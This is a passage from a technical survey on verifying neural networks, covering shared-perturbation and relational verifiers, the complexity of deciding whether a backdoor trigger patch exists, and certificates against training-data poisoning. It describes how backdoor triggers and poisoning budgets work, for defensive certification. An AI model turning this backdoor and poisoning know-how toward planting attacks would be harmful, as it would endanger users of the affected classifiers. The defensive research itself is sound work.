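| CIFAR-10, small, robust training (DiffAI) | 5/255 | 53.6% | 51.6% | 59.8% |
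| CIFAR-10, residual network, standard training | 1/255 | 56.0% | 55.0% | 57.0% |
| Digits, small, standard training | 0.10 | 32.8% | 18.0% | 36.2% |
| Digits, large, robust training (DiffAI) | 0.20 | 89.6% | 87.0% | 91.4% |

α,β-CROWN did better than RACoon on all eleven networks, even though it treats every image separately. Given enough time, splitting ReLUs helped more than linking the runs. The comparison somewhat favours α,β-CROWN, because RACoon usually finishes within seconds and cannot use the remaining minutes. RABBit, which both splits ReLUs and links the runs, improved on α,β-CROWN by 1.0 to 6.2 points. That range is a better estimate of what linking adds than RACoon's lead of up to 22 points over methods that never split.

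RABBit is sound but incomplete, and like RACoon it does not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. According to *RABBit*, verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which are complete for single inputs, become incomplete when the property involves a shared perturbation. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) gives developers a way to prepare a network for proofs about shared perturbations during training.

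### Pairs of nearby inputs

"Relational verification" also covers properties that have nothing to do with a shared change. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, study global robustness, which requires that

for every x and x′ in a region with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ ε, |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ d,

where N is one of the network's outputs and d is the largest permitted difference. A cruise control system, for instance, should not react very differently to two similar situations. Unlike local robustness, this property fixes neither of the two inputs.

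The tool SABRE tracks the difference between the two runs at every unit. If the inputs of a ReLU in the two runs differ by Δ, its outputs differ by an amount between 0 and Δ. When the sign of Δ is unknown, the linear bounds have to cover both signs, which makes them loose. SABRE therefore splits on the sign of Δ, whereas earlier tools split on the sign of one run's input. In a small example network, an ordinary split limits the output difference to between −0.15 and 0.15. SABRE's split raises the lower bound to −0.067.

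Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. It solved more problems in less time than tools that split on individual runs. SABRE is still incomplete, because knowing the sign of the difference between two runs does not determine whether the ReLU is active in either one.

None of these results rules out a trigger, because they only compare an input with its neighbours. It is also unclear whether SABRE's splits would help with shared perturbations. If an attacker adds the same δ to two images, δ cancels out of the difference between them. The sign of every difference in the first layer is therefore already known, so the splits could only help in later layers.

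### Treating a patch as a shared perturbation

RACoon and RABBit bound the effect of small changes to the whole image, while Pham and Sun check large changes to a few pixels. Setting the pixels under the patch to mid-grey (0.5) in every image, for a given patch position, connects the two. Every possible patch at that position is then a shared perturbation of the grey-painted images that changes the patch pixels by at most 0.5 and leaves all other pixels unchanged.

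The trigger check also needs a different margin: the score for the image's correct label minus the score for t. If at least one image has a margin of 0 or more under every permitted perturbation, though not necessarily the same image each time, no patch at that position makes the network classify all the images as t. Joint bounds could then replace the separately computed ones in Pham and Sun's batches, and the sequential test would not change.

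Better bounds alone would not always be enough. In the fragile toy network, x2 is already 0.5 for both inputs, and the patch can change it by up to 0.5. Each separate bound falls to −0.45. The joint bound of −0.2 is closer to a proof but still below zero, so the verifier would also have to split.

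## How much harder the trigger question is to decide

Every trigger check described so far can run out of time or end in "unknown". Better tools will help, but the difficulty is partly in the question itself. Complexity theory ranks yes-or-no questions by how fast the computing time for the hardest cases grows with the size of the input. Here the input is the network and its specification. In a September 2026 preprint, Wurm classifies several security properties of networks this way and places one version of the trigger question one level above local robustness.

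### "For all" and "there is ... such that for all"

A question belongs to the class P if some method always answers it in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For example, a solution to a logical formula certifies that the formula can be solved. A question belongs to co-NP if every "no" answer has such a certificate. "For all" questions are often in co-NP, because a single counterexample shows that the answer is no. A question is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other question in the class can be translated into it. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for complete questions in NP or co-NP.

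Local robustness is a "for all" question, and the activation pattern of a counterexample is enough to certify a "no". The pattern has one bit per ReLU, which records whether that ReLU's input is negative. As Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, the network is linear once the pattern fixes every ReLU, so a single linear program can find a violating input or show that the pattern allows none. In the two-unit network used earlier to explain local robustness, the certificate at ε = 0.21 is two bits, which record that both ReLU inputs are positive.

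*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2021) shows that finding such a violation is NP-hard even for networks with one layer. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a network is locally robust within a box around one input is co-NP-complete. Alsmann and colleagues show that the search for a violation remains NP-complete when the network uses fixed-precision arithmetic.

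The trigger question has the form "there is a patch such that, for all inputs, the network answers t". Checking a patch against all inputs is itself a co-NP question, so the patch alone is not a certificate that a program can check quickly. Questions of this form make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A program could solve them by guessing a certificate and checking it with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any NP or co-NP question in one step. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" leads to a higher level. Researchers conjecture that all the levels differ. If the first two were the same, all the higher ones would equal them too, which is called a "collapse" of the hierarchy.

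The level rises because of the switch between "there is" and "for all", not because a property links several runs. For example, a credit score is monotone if it never falls when a certain input rises, and checking this means comparing two runs of the network. Wurm shows that deciding this is still only co-NP-complete, because the property uses "for all" twice and never "there is". *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) gives the same classification for a whole language of such properties.

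### A patch that works on a whole region

Wurm's version of the trigger question asks whether

there is a τ in G^I such that, for every x in A, f(x[I ↦ τ]) = t.

Here I is the set of patch pixels, G is a finite set of permitted values, and A is a region of inputs defined by linear inequalities. The notation x[I ↦ τ] means the input x with its patch pixels overwritten by τ. Wurm proves that the trigger question is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for ReLU networks.

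One half of the proof shows that the question is in Σ₂ᵖ. A 3 × 3 grey patch takes only nine bytes to write down, so it can serve as the guess. Checking the guess means checking that the network outputs t for every input in A with these nine pixels fixed, which is an ordinary verification query and therefore a co-NP question.

The other half shows that no question in Σ₂ᵖ is harder. It starts from a known complete question, which asks whether

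there are truth values u such that, for all truth values v, ψ(u, v) is true.

ψ is a logical formula, and its negation is a list of m clauses joined by "and", each of which joins three conditions by "or". Wurm builds a ReLU network that takes u and v as inputs, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and counts how many of the m clauses hold. This count is the score for one label. The score for the target label is always m − ½, so the target wins exactly when at least one clause fails, which is when ψ is true. The patch covers the inputs u, and the inputs v are free. A trigger is therefore a choice of u that makes ψ true for every v.

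With the two clauses "u or v" and "u or not v", a patch that sets u to 0 makes one clause fail whatever v is, so the count is 1 and the target's score of 1.5 is higher. If the patch sets u to 1, both clauses hold, the count is 2 and the target loses. So 0 is a trigger and 1 is not. The free inputs may also take values between 0 and 1, but Wurm designs the network so that such a value never satisfies more clauses than the nearest whole number does.

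The patch pixels in this proof have only two values. The proof also works for ordinary grey pixels if the first layer treats levels 0 to 127 as "false" and 128 to 255 as "true", a small change that Wurm does not spell out.

### What the theorem rules out

A complete robustness verifier acts as an oracle for co-NP questions. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no program can settle every trigger question with polynomially many calls to such a verifier, even if it builds a new network for each call and chooses each query based on earlier answers.

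The theorem does not rule out methods that sometimes answer "unknown" or methods that make exponentially many queries. One query for each possible 3 × 3 patch would settle the question, but there are 256⁹ such patches.

The evidence for the theorem is good, although the preprint is only weeks old. Wurm discloses that a large language model proposed some of the definitions and drafted arguments, and states that he checked every proof himself. The proof for triggers is about a page long and rests on standard results, so other researchers can check it easily. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) also makes the theorem plausible. It studies sets of input features that fix a network's label whatever the other features are, and shows that checking a given set is co-NP-complete and finding a small one is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. A trigger is similar, except that the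 attacker chooses the pixels' values instead of their positions.

The more serious limit is that the theorem is about the worst case. The hard networks in the proof are logical formulas in disguise, and a network trained on photographs may be much easier to check. Marro and Lombardi acknowledge the same limit in their own results, but note that "there is ... for all" formulas are in practice much harder to solve than formulas with "there is" alone. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) shows, under a standard assumption, that hard cases of ordinary verification do not depend on finely tuned weights, since they stay hard after small random changes to every weight. This result does not cover triggers. (Cryptographic proofs that some planted backdoors are undetectable are a separate matter.)

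### A finite list of images

Most practical trigger checks use a finite set of test images T instead of a region. "For every x in T" is then only a list of |T| conditions, so the second quantifier disappears. Wurm does not treat this case, but it is easy to classify using his lemma on which questions belong to which level.

The certificate for a trigger consists of the patch and one activation pattern for each image. For 16 images and a network with 100 ReLUs, the patterns take 1,600 bits. With the patterns fixed, the network's output on every image is a linear function of the patch pixels, and one linear program determines whether any pixel values give the target label on all the images. If pixels can take only finitely many values, the patch alone is enough, because it can be checked by pasting it onto each image and running the network. Deciding whether a trigger exists for a finite list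 of images is therefore in NP, and deciding whether there is none is in co-NP. This is still true if the trigger may fail on up to k images, since the certificate can include a list of those images.

The fragile toy network has two test inputs and two ReLUs, so there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations of active and inactive ReLUs across the inputs. A patch that overwrites x2 can give both inputs label A only if the second ReLU is active for the first input and the first ReLU is active for the second. The linear program for this combination requires x2 < 0.45 and x2 > 0.55, which is impossible. The other 15 combinations also fail, so no trigger exists. Proving that no trigger exists requires accounting for every combination, and there are 2^(n·k) of them for n ReLUs and k images. Adding a third ReLU to this network would raise the number from 16 to 64.

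The finite question is still hard in the worst case, even for one image. If the patch covers every input of Wurm's clause-counting network, and the attacker's target is the label the network outputs when all the clauses hold, then finding a trigger means finding an assignment that satisfies the formula, which is NP-hard.

Sampled checks are thus easier to decide in principle, because one query to a complete verifier can settle them. Boetius and Leue construct such a query by placing copies of the network side by side, one for each image. VPN instead excludes failed patches one at a time. The question about 16 images does not require this, so it is a weakness of the algorithm. Wurm's theorem does not apply to Pham and Sun's batch check, because that check covers only a finite set of images. Wurm nevertheless presents the theorem as a lower limit on the difficulty of the problem that Pham and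 Sun address.

A patch found by a sampled check may still fail on images outside T. But if the check proves that no patch works on all of T, then no patch works on all of any region that contains T. Ruling out triggers that fail on a few images still requires a statistical test like Pham and Sun's.

*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* gives a lower bound on a network's accuracy on a fixed dataset when the same perturbation, limited in size, is applied to every image. If a verifier finds the lowest accuracy that one such perturbation can cause on each batch of N images, the average over the batches is the bound, and no statistical estimate is needed. The bound may be too pessimistic, because the worst perturbation can differ from batch to batch.

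A user could also try to settle the question for a whole region with sampled checks. A program finds a patch that works on a list of sampled inputs, then uses a verifier to check whether it works on the whole region. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the list and starts again. With finitely many patches, this loop always ends, because each round rules out at least one. But by Wurm's theorem, the number of rounds cannot stay polynomial for every network unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

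### Patch pixels that can take any real value

Gradient searches and most verifiers treat pixels as real numbers. Wurm shows that the trigger question for a region of real-valued inputs is still in Σ₂ᵖ, but says it is open whether the question is also Σ₂ᵖ-hard.

His proof fails here because the attacker can avoid choosing a truth value for u. From a patch pixel z, the network computes 2(z − ½) to represent "u is true" and 2(½ − z) to represent "u is false", with both clipped to [0, 1]. These are 1 and 0 at z = 1, and 0 and 1 at z = 0, but both are 0 at z = ½. Setting z = ½ never satisfies more clauses than setting it to 0 or 1 would, and the attacker wants clauses to fail.

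The single clause "u or not u or u" is true for both truth values of u, so no patch with values 0 and 1 can be a trigger. At z = ½, the network does not count the clause as satisfied and outputs the target label. This is why the solver in the earlier example returns an unusable patch.

Wurm suggests this may explain why gradient searches reconstruct "triggers" that nobody planted. The example supports that explanation only weakly for ordinary images, because the target label scores highest for every z between 0.25 and 0.625. That range contains 96 of the 256 grey levels, so an attacker could store such a patch in a normal image file. The explanation fits better where inputs are binary, such as a list of features that a program either has or lacks.

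| Inputs that the patch must work on | Permitted pixel values | Does a trigger exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Every input in a region | a finite set | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Every input in a region | any real number in a range | in Σ₂ᵖ, hardness open |
| A finite list of images | a finite set | NP-complete |
| A finite list of images | any real number in a range | NP-complete |

The first two rows are Wurm's results, and the last two follow from the derivation above.

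### When the weights are uncertain

In all of these questions the weights are known numbers. If the weights can also vary, the constraints contain products of unknowns, so fixing an activation pattern no longer leaves a linear program.

Even a network without ReLUs shows the difference. Suppose the input is 1 and two consecutive layers each multiply by the same weight θ, which lies between 1.4 and 1.5. The output is θ². If the query is whether the output can be exactly 2, the only solution is θ = √2, which has no exact decimal form. With many weights, the products can express any system of polynomial equations.

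Questions equivalent to asking whether such a system has a real solution are complete for the class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, which contains NP. According to *Why ReLU?* (2026), researchers believe that ∃ℝ is strictly larger than NP partly because its certificates are real numbers that may have no short exact description.

Wurm considers networks in which each weight may lie anywhere in its own interval. He proves that deciding whether some allowed weights and some permitted input lead to an unsafe output is ∃ℝ-complete. This holds even for networks without ReLUs, for which every standard verification question is in P when the weights are fixed. It also holds if the intervals shrink as the network grows. For ReLU networks, deciding whether all allowed weights are safe is equally hard.

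The main step of the proof expresses a·b = 1. Two connections share one weight q. The first multiplies q by a unit's value a, and the second multiplies q by the constant 1, so that q itself appears at the output. The specification requires q = b and q·a = 1. The proof therefore needs a network that uses some weights more than once, as convolutional networks do. It is an open question whether the result also holds when every connection has its own weight.

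Developers therefore cannot generally add the weights as variables to a mixed-integer linear program and keep its size polynomial, unless ∃ℝ equals NP. However, nobody knows how ∃ℝ compares with Σ₂ᵖ, so the result does not show that the problem with uncertain weights is strictly harder than the trigger problem.

Training raises the same difficulty. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that it is ∃ℝ-complete to decide whether any weights bring the total error below a given threshold. The certificate is the list of weights. According to *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), later work extended this result to fully connected ReLU networks with only two inputs and two outputs.

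### Why this does not settle training certificates

A training certificate also involves many possible weights, which are the weights A(D′) that the training procedure produces from each permitted dataset D′. They do not form one of Wurm's boxes, because they usually depend on each other.

The nearest-mean learner from earlier shows the difference. Its weights are the two means, 0.15 for B and 0.85 for A, and the attacker may move one training example. This can raise the mean for B to 0.6 or lower the mean for A to 0.4, so a box that contains every possible result also contains the pair (0.6, 0.4), which would give the input 0.8 label B. But the attacker would have to move two examples to produce that pair. When only one is moved, 0.8 keeps label A, so its certificate holds.

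*MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) makes the same distinction. If the prediction is correct for every set of weights in an enclosing box, the certificate holds, but a failure somewhere in the box proves nothing. Wurm's theorem is relevant to checking the box when the network shares weights, but it does not show that the certificate itself is ∃ℝ-hard, because another method might avoid the box. *MIBP-Cert* also states that computing tight bounds on the trained model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, citing Marro and Lombardi. Their theorem is about a different task, finding weights that make a network robust at one input.

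For training on a real computer, there is a limit on how hard the certificate question can be. If the data have a fixed number of bits, the random choices are fixed in advance and training takes polynomial time, the question is by definition in co-NP, like local robustness. An altered dataset that changes the prediction proves that the answer is "no", and anyone can check this by training on it. This limit helps little in practice, because checking one candidate takes a full training run instead of a single run of the network.

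A related question is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, which are very simple models. The question is whether an attacker can flip fewer than κ training labels so that some linear classifier fits all the changed data and gives one test point the attacker's label. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves this by translating the vertex cover problem, which asks for a small set of points in a graph that touches every edge, into a training set with one example for each point and one for each edge. The question doesn't specify a training procedure and accepts any linear classifier that fits, so this is not quite a training certificate. In one dataset of handwritten digits, the paper's tool found that flipping two labels out of thousands could make a linear classifier classify a particular 0 as a 4.

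## Certifying predictions against changes to the training data

A training certificate covers every network that the training procedure A could produce from a permitted dataset D′:

{f_θ : θ = A(D′) for some D′ in 𝒟}.

Every network trained on an allowed version of the dataset must give the input x0 the same label. This condition only makes sense if the training algorithm A returns exactly one network per dataset. The methods below that analyse gradient descent therefore fix the starting weights, the order of the training examples, the step size and the number of steps, and let the attacker change only the data. A certificate for one random seed does not apply to another.

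### Poisoning budgets

Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, define a bounded budget by three numbers. The attacker picks at most n training examples and may change the features of each by at most ε and its label by at most ν:

‖x̃_i − x_i‖ ≤ ε and ‖ỹ_i − y_i‖ ≤ ν for each chosen example i.

This describes clean-label poisoning when ν = 0, and label flipping when ε = 0 and the attacker can choose any label. If the budget is unbounded, the attacker may add or remove up to n examples, whatever they contain.

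In *FullCert*, the attacker may alter every training example but may not change any feature by more than ε. This limit on size covers different attacks from a limit n on the number of changed examples. Slipping fifty strange images into a collection of 60,000 exceeds any small ε, while adding faint noise to every image exceeds any small n.

In practice, the developer has only the dataset they received, which may already be poisoned. A certificate computed from it is still useful. If the attacker altered at most n examples by at most ε, changes within the same limits would turn the poisoned dataset back into the clean one. The certificate therefore covers the clean dataset, and the prediction is the same one that clean training would have given. If the attacker may have inserted examples, the program considers every way of removing up to n examples from the dataset.

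### The first certificates, for decision trees

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) takes this second approach. A decision tree classifies an input by asking a series of yes-or-no questions, and the learning program picks each question to separate the labels as well as possible. The paper's tool, Antidote, proves that a prediction would stay the same whichever n training examples came from an attacker.

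Their small example trains a decision tree on 13 numbers, each labeled white or black. The best single split is between numbers that are at most 10 and numbers above 10. Seven of the nine numbers in the first group are white, and all four in the second are black. The tree therefore classifies the number 5 as white. If an attacker may have contributed up to two of the numbers, checking every case by retraining takes 92 trees: 78 with two numbers removed, 13 with one removed, and the original.

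Antidote replaces the 92 trees with one calculation on counts. It first shows that "at most 10" is still the best question, or tied for best, after any such removal. It then bounds the share of white numbers on that side. The share is lowest if two white numbers are removed (5 of 7, or 71%) and highest if both black numbers are removed (100%). White is the majority in every case, so the prediction is certified.

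The same method works on much larger datasets. For one image from the MNIST ones and sevens, Antidote proved in 90 seconds that the prediction would stay the same with up to 192 malicious training examples, which covers about 10^432 possible datasets. A single input follows only one path through each tree, so Antidote does not need to build whole trees. Like most verifiers, it is sound but incomplete, meaning that its proofs are correct but it cannot prove every robust prediction.

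Neural networks are harder to certify because their training does not reduce to counts. Each example's gradient can affect every weight, and the changed weights affect the gradients at all later steps.

### Interval bounds on gradient descent

In each step of gradient descent, the training program takes a batch of b examples, computes the gradient g_i of the loss on each, and moves the weights against the average:

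θ_t = θ_{t−1} − α·(1/b)·Σ_i g_i(θ_{t−1}),

where α is the step size. Abstract Gradient Training, the method in the 2024 paper by Sosnin and colleagues, runs this calculation with a range for every weight instead of a single number. Each step has four parts:

1. A forward pass with ranges for the weights, and for any features the attacker may alter, gives a range for each score.
2. A backward pass through the network gives a range for the gradient of each example.
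3. The program combines these ranges into one for the average gradient, allowing for at most n altered examples.
4. It subtracts α times this range from the current range of the weights.

In the third part, suppose the gradient of example i with respect to one weight is at most u_i if the example is clean and at most ũ_i if the attacker may alter it. The average is then at most

(1/b)·(Σ_i u_i + the n largest values of ũ_i − u_i).

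The lower bound works the same way. The program picks the n worst examples separately for each weight, although a real attacker has to choose one set of n for all the weights. It also lets the attacker choose again in every batch. Both simplifications are sound but widen the ranges.

With an unbounded budget, a single inserted example could have an arbitrarily large gradient, so the training program must also clip each example's gradient to lie between −κ and κ. Then n inserted examples shift the sum of the gradients by at most n·κ. The certificate applies only to a network that the developer trained with this clipping.

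### Two steps by hand

A model with one weight, θ, shows how the ranges behave. It predicts θx with loss ½(θx − y)², so the gradient is (θx − y)·x. Training starts at θ = 0 with step size 0.5 on four identical examples, each with x = 1 and y = 1. The attacker may set one label to any value from −1 to 1.

In the first step, the three clean gradients are −1 and the fourth lies between −1 and 1, so the average lies between −1 and −0.5. The exact range of θ after this step is therefore 0.25 to 0.5.

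In the second step, each clean gradient is θ − 1, which lies between −0.75 and −0.5. The fourth gradient lies between −0.75 and 1.5, so the average of the four lies between −0.75 and 0. The new range for θ runs from 0.25 − 0.5·0 = 0.25 to 0.5 + 0.5·0.75 = 0.875.

The true range is narrower, from 0.375 to 0.75. If m is the average of the four labels, θ is m/2 after one step and 3m/4 after two, and m lies between 0.5 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0.25 because it uses 0.25 for θ at the start of the second step but 0.5 for the same θ inside the gradient.

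Suppose the model answers A if θx is above 0.3. For the input x = 2, the interval lower bound on θx is 0.5, which certifies the answer A. For x = 1, the lower bound is 0.25, so the program cannot certify the prediction, even though it is safe because the true minimum is 0.375. For a real network, this last stage is a forward pass with ranges for the weights, and the prediction is certified if the lowest possible score of its label is above the highest possible score of every other label.

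The intervals become looser as training continues. *FullCert* points out that subtracting one interval from another adds their widths, so a weight's interval can never shrink. The interval for θ runs from −0.31 to 1.72 after four steps and is about 28 wide after ten, although the true range never gets wider than 0.5.

### Results with interval bounds

*FullCert* therefore recommends training for few steps and keeping the steps small. Its experiments used Two-Moons, a toy dataset of points in two interleaved half circles, and the ones and sevens from MNIST. The attacker could alter every training example and the test input. With models trained from scratch, *FullCert* certified correct predictions for 75% of test points on Two-Moons with ε = 0.001, and for 60% of the digits with ε = 0.0001. Random guessing between two digits is right half the time, and an ε of 0.0001 is about a fortieth of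 one grey level on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

The results improve if only some of the examples can be poisoned and the batches are large, because the altered gradients then make up a smaller part of each average. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) trained a small image classifier to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out one rare disease. They then fine-tuned only the last layer on batches of 6,000 images, half of which showed that disease. The certified accuracy fell to the level of the original model only when 600 of those 3,000 images could carry a wrong label. When the features could be changed instead, it fell that far only with about 500 altered images and an ε above 0.02.

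These budgets are large partly because most of the network does not change during fine-tuning. The certificate treats the pre-trained layers as fixed, so it does not protect against poisoning of the data used to train them. The same is true of a car-steering network in which Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the final layers.

Computing the intervals typically adds less than twice the normal training time. The intervals are loose for classifiers with many labels, because the usual loss function for such classifiers has poor interval bounds. For the ten MNIST digits, Sosnin and colleagues first had to compress each image from 784 numbers to 32.

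### Solving each step exactly

MIBP-Cert, a tool by Lorenz and colleagues, treats a whole training step as one optimisation problem, which avoids the error in the hand calculation. The constraints describe the permitted data, the forward pass, the loss, the gradients and the update. They include the products of unknowns mentioned earlier and an on/off variable for each ReLU. A solver finds the lowest and highest values each updated weight can take, and the next step starts from these ranges.

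For the one-weight model, the second step simplifies to

θ_2 = 0.5·θ_1 + 0.5·m.

With θ_1 between 0.25 and 0.5 and m between 0.5 and 1, the result lies between 0.375 and 0.75, which is the true range.

Something can still go wrong between steps. MIBP-Cert keeps only the range of θ_1 and forgets which label produced each value, so the attacker can in effect use one label in the first step and another in the second. That does no harm here because the same label is worst in both. With a step size of 1.5, however, the second step becomes θ_2 = −0.5·θ_1 + 1.5·m, and a low label in the first step raises the final result. The ranges after two steps are:

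| Method | Step size 0.5 | Step size 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 0.25 to 0.875 | −0.75 to 1.875 |
| Exact within each step | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0 to 1.125 |
| Exact over both steps | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.75 |

The effect can be large in real training. In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues trained a model with 10 weights for 14 steps on 128 points arranged in half moons, and let the attacker flip one label. The table gives the total width of the ranges for all 10 weights, with the running time in brackets.

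| Encoding | One step at a time | All 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 339.7 (2.2 s) | not applicable |
| Linear relaxation | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Exact | 198.5 (290 s) | 15.3 (3,240 s) |

Solving each training step exactly removed less than half of the width of the bounds, while solving the whole run together removed over 95%. When only one label is flipped, the effect can be found without a solver by retraining the model on every possible flip. Sosnin and colleagues did this in 128 training runs and used the results to confirm that the exact bounds were correct.

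Lorenz and colleagues tested MIBP-Cert on networks with two layers of up to 20 units, with every training example open to change. Certified accuracy on Two-Moons was:

| ε | Sosnin and colleagues (2024) | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| 0.001 | 82.3% | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| 0.01 | 69.0% | 71.5% | 81.4% |

The exact steps make no difference for tiny changes but help with larger ones. On a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, MIBP-Cert certified 94% of predictions as correct at ε = 0.001, compared with 83% for FullCert. At ε = 0.01, MIBP-Cert certified 51% and FullCert 38%.

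However, the method is slow. At the smallest ε, an epoch (one pass through the training data) took 19 seconds on Two-Moons, compared with 0.05 seconds or less for the interval methods, and larger values of ε took longer. Running time also grows quickly with the size of the network. At ε = 0.01, the first epoch took 4.8 seconds for a network with 102 weights and 27.7 seconds for one with 152. Each epoch was only one training step, because all 100 training points were in a single batch, and Lorenz and colleagues trained for five to ten epochs.

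An optimisation problem can also describe budgets that intervals cannot. Lorenz and colleagues applied MIBP-Cert to a health survey of 714 people over 50, some of whom had not answered the questions on mental health. When they allowed any valid answer in place of each missing one, 98.6% of test predictions were certified. When they instead allowed for people having rated their mental health one level too high, 91.5% were certified. Neither case involves an attacker, but both require working out which changes to the data could alter a prediction, as certifying against poisoning does.

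### An exact answer for the whole training run

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, put the data changes, every training step and the test-set predictions into one optimisation problem. They describe this as the first sound and complete method for verifying models trained by gradient descent against poisoning. The method is complete only when the starting point and data order are fixed and the solver has enough time.

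Any solution the solver finds is a real poisoned dataset, which the developer can confirm by training on it. The solver also keeps a proven limit on the damage that any permitted dataset could do. When the most damaging dataset found reaches that limit, the solver has found the exact worst case. If time runs out first, the limit is still a valid certificate, and the gap between it and the damage from that dataset shows how far the limit might be from the exact worst case.

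All the experiments used a single linear layer and a limit of one hour:

| Data | Training examples | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, two species | 80 | 8 examples replaced by arbitrary ones |
| Diabetes progression | 320 | 50 labels changed by up to 0.5 |
| Half moons, 9 features | 100 | different numbers of flipped labels |

On the half-moons dataset, the solver could prove the exact worst case only for up to five flipped labels. There are about 79 million ways to flip up to five labels out of 100, so retraining on each of them would take a lot of computation even for such a small model. With six or more flips, the method still gave a certificate, but not an exact one.

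Earlier incomplete methods certified nothing in these settings. Sosnin and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets, where each poisoned example has more influence than in the work that introduced those methods. So interval methods work best with large batches, exact methods can only handle small datasets, and neither has certified the full training of a large network.

### Voting over disjoint parts of the data

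The methods so far analyse the developer's existing training procedure. Another approach changes the procedure to make the certificate easy to compute. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. It assigns each example to a part using a fixed hash function, which computes a number from the example's content. Inserting or removing one example therefore changes only one part, and so at most one vote.

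Let N_A be the number of votes for the winning label A and N_B the number for another label B. One changed vote can take a vote from A and give it to B, which shrinks the gap by 2. The prediction therefore withstands

r = ⌊(N_A − N_B − τ)/2⌋

insertions or removals, where the half brackets mean rounding down. The value of τ is 0 if A would win a tie with B and 1 if B would. With more than two labels, the smallest r over all the other labels counts.

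For example, suppose that 62 of 100 models vote for A, 30 for B and 8 for C, and that A wins ties. The gap between A and B is 32, so r = 16. If 16 votes switch from A to B, they tie at 46 and A still wins, but if 17 switch, B wins 47 to 45. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one insertion, so the same vote withstands 8 replacements. If the hash function ignores labels, a flipped label affects only one part, and the vote withstands 16 flips.

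This proof does not depend on how the individual models work. They may be networks of any size, as long as training on the same part of the data always gives the same model. The guarantee is deterministic and holds whatever the attacker puts into the inserted examples.

The method's weak point is accuracy, because each model trains on only a fraction of the data. Splitting the 60,000 MNIST training images into 3,000 parts leaves about 20 labeled images per part, which is enough for a task as easy as recognizing digits. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 inserted images on MNIST, but only nine on CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to learn from a small sample.

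In the 2025 paper, Sosnin and colleagues compare voting with their interval method on MNIST with flipped labels. Voting gave the stronger guarantee in every case they tested, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the interval bounds took a few seconds. Voting also certifies the combined predictions of those models, whereas the interval method certifies the network the developer meant to use.

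### Smoothing over the training data

Randomized smoothing can certify predictions against changes to the training data as well as changes to the input. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) applied it to flipped labels in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method flips each training label at random with some probability q, trains a model on the result, and uses it to make a prediction. The smoothed classifier returns the label that is most likely to be predicted over all the random flips. Since the labels are already noisy, a few more flips by an attacker can change the probability of each prediction only slightly.

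Suppose the noise flips each training label with probability q = 0.3, and label A wins with probability 0.9. If the attacker flips one training label, the probability that this label has its original value after the noise is added falls from 0.7 to 0.3. In the worst case, A always wins when the label has its original value, which accounts for 0.7 of the 0.9. The remaining 0.2 comes from cases where the label has the other value. The attack reduces the 0.7 to 0.3 and raises the 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.7/0.3 ≈ 0.47. A still wins with probability of at least about 0.77, so the prediction is certified against one flip. For two flips, the same calculation gives exactly 0.50, which is not a majority.

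For most models, the developer would have to estimate the 0.9 by training many times, and the guarantee would hold only with high probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this for linear models by using a formula that bounds the probability directly, so their certificates are deterministic. Sosnin and colleagues reported in a 2025 comparison that interval bounds can give better results than this method when few labels are flipped.

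BagFlip, by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), combines random flips with training on random samples of the data. It covers changes to both labels and discrete features. According to *FullCert*, BagFlip has to train 1,000 models, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. FullCert and BagFlip were compared on two tasks, and each did well on only one. FullCert handled tiny changes to every feature in Two-Moons, and BagFlip handled one flipped feature or label in a small percentage of the MNIST ones and sevens.

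### Certificates that also cover a trigger

A backdoor attack changes the training data and later the input. An ordinary training certificate treats the input as fixed, but it still gives some protection. The developer can compute a certificate for an image that already contains the trigger. If the certificate holds, clean training would have given the image the same label, so the poisoned data did not cause the prediction. The label may still be wrong, because the trigger might also cause a network trained on clean data to misclassify the image.

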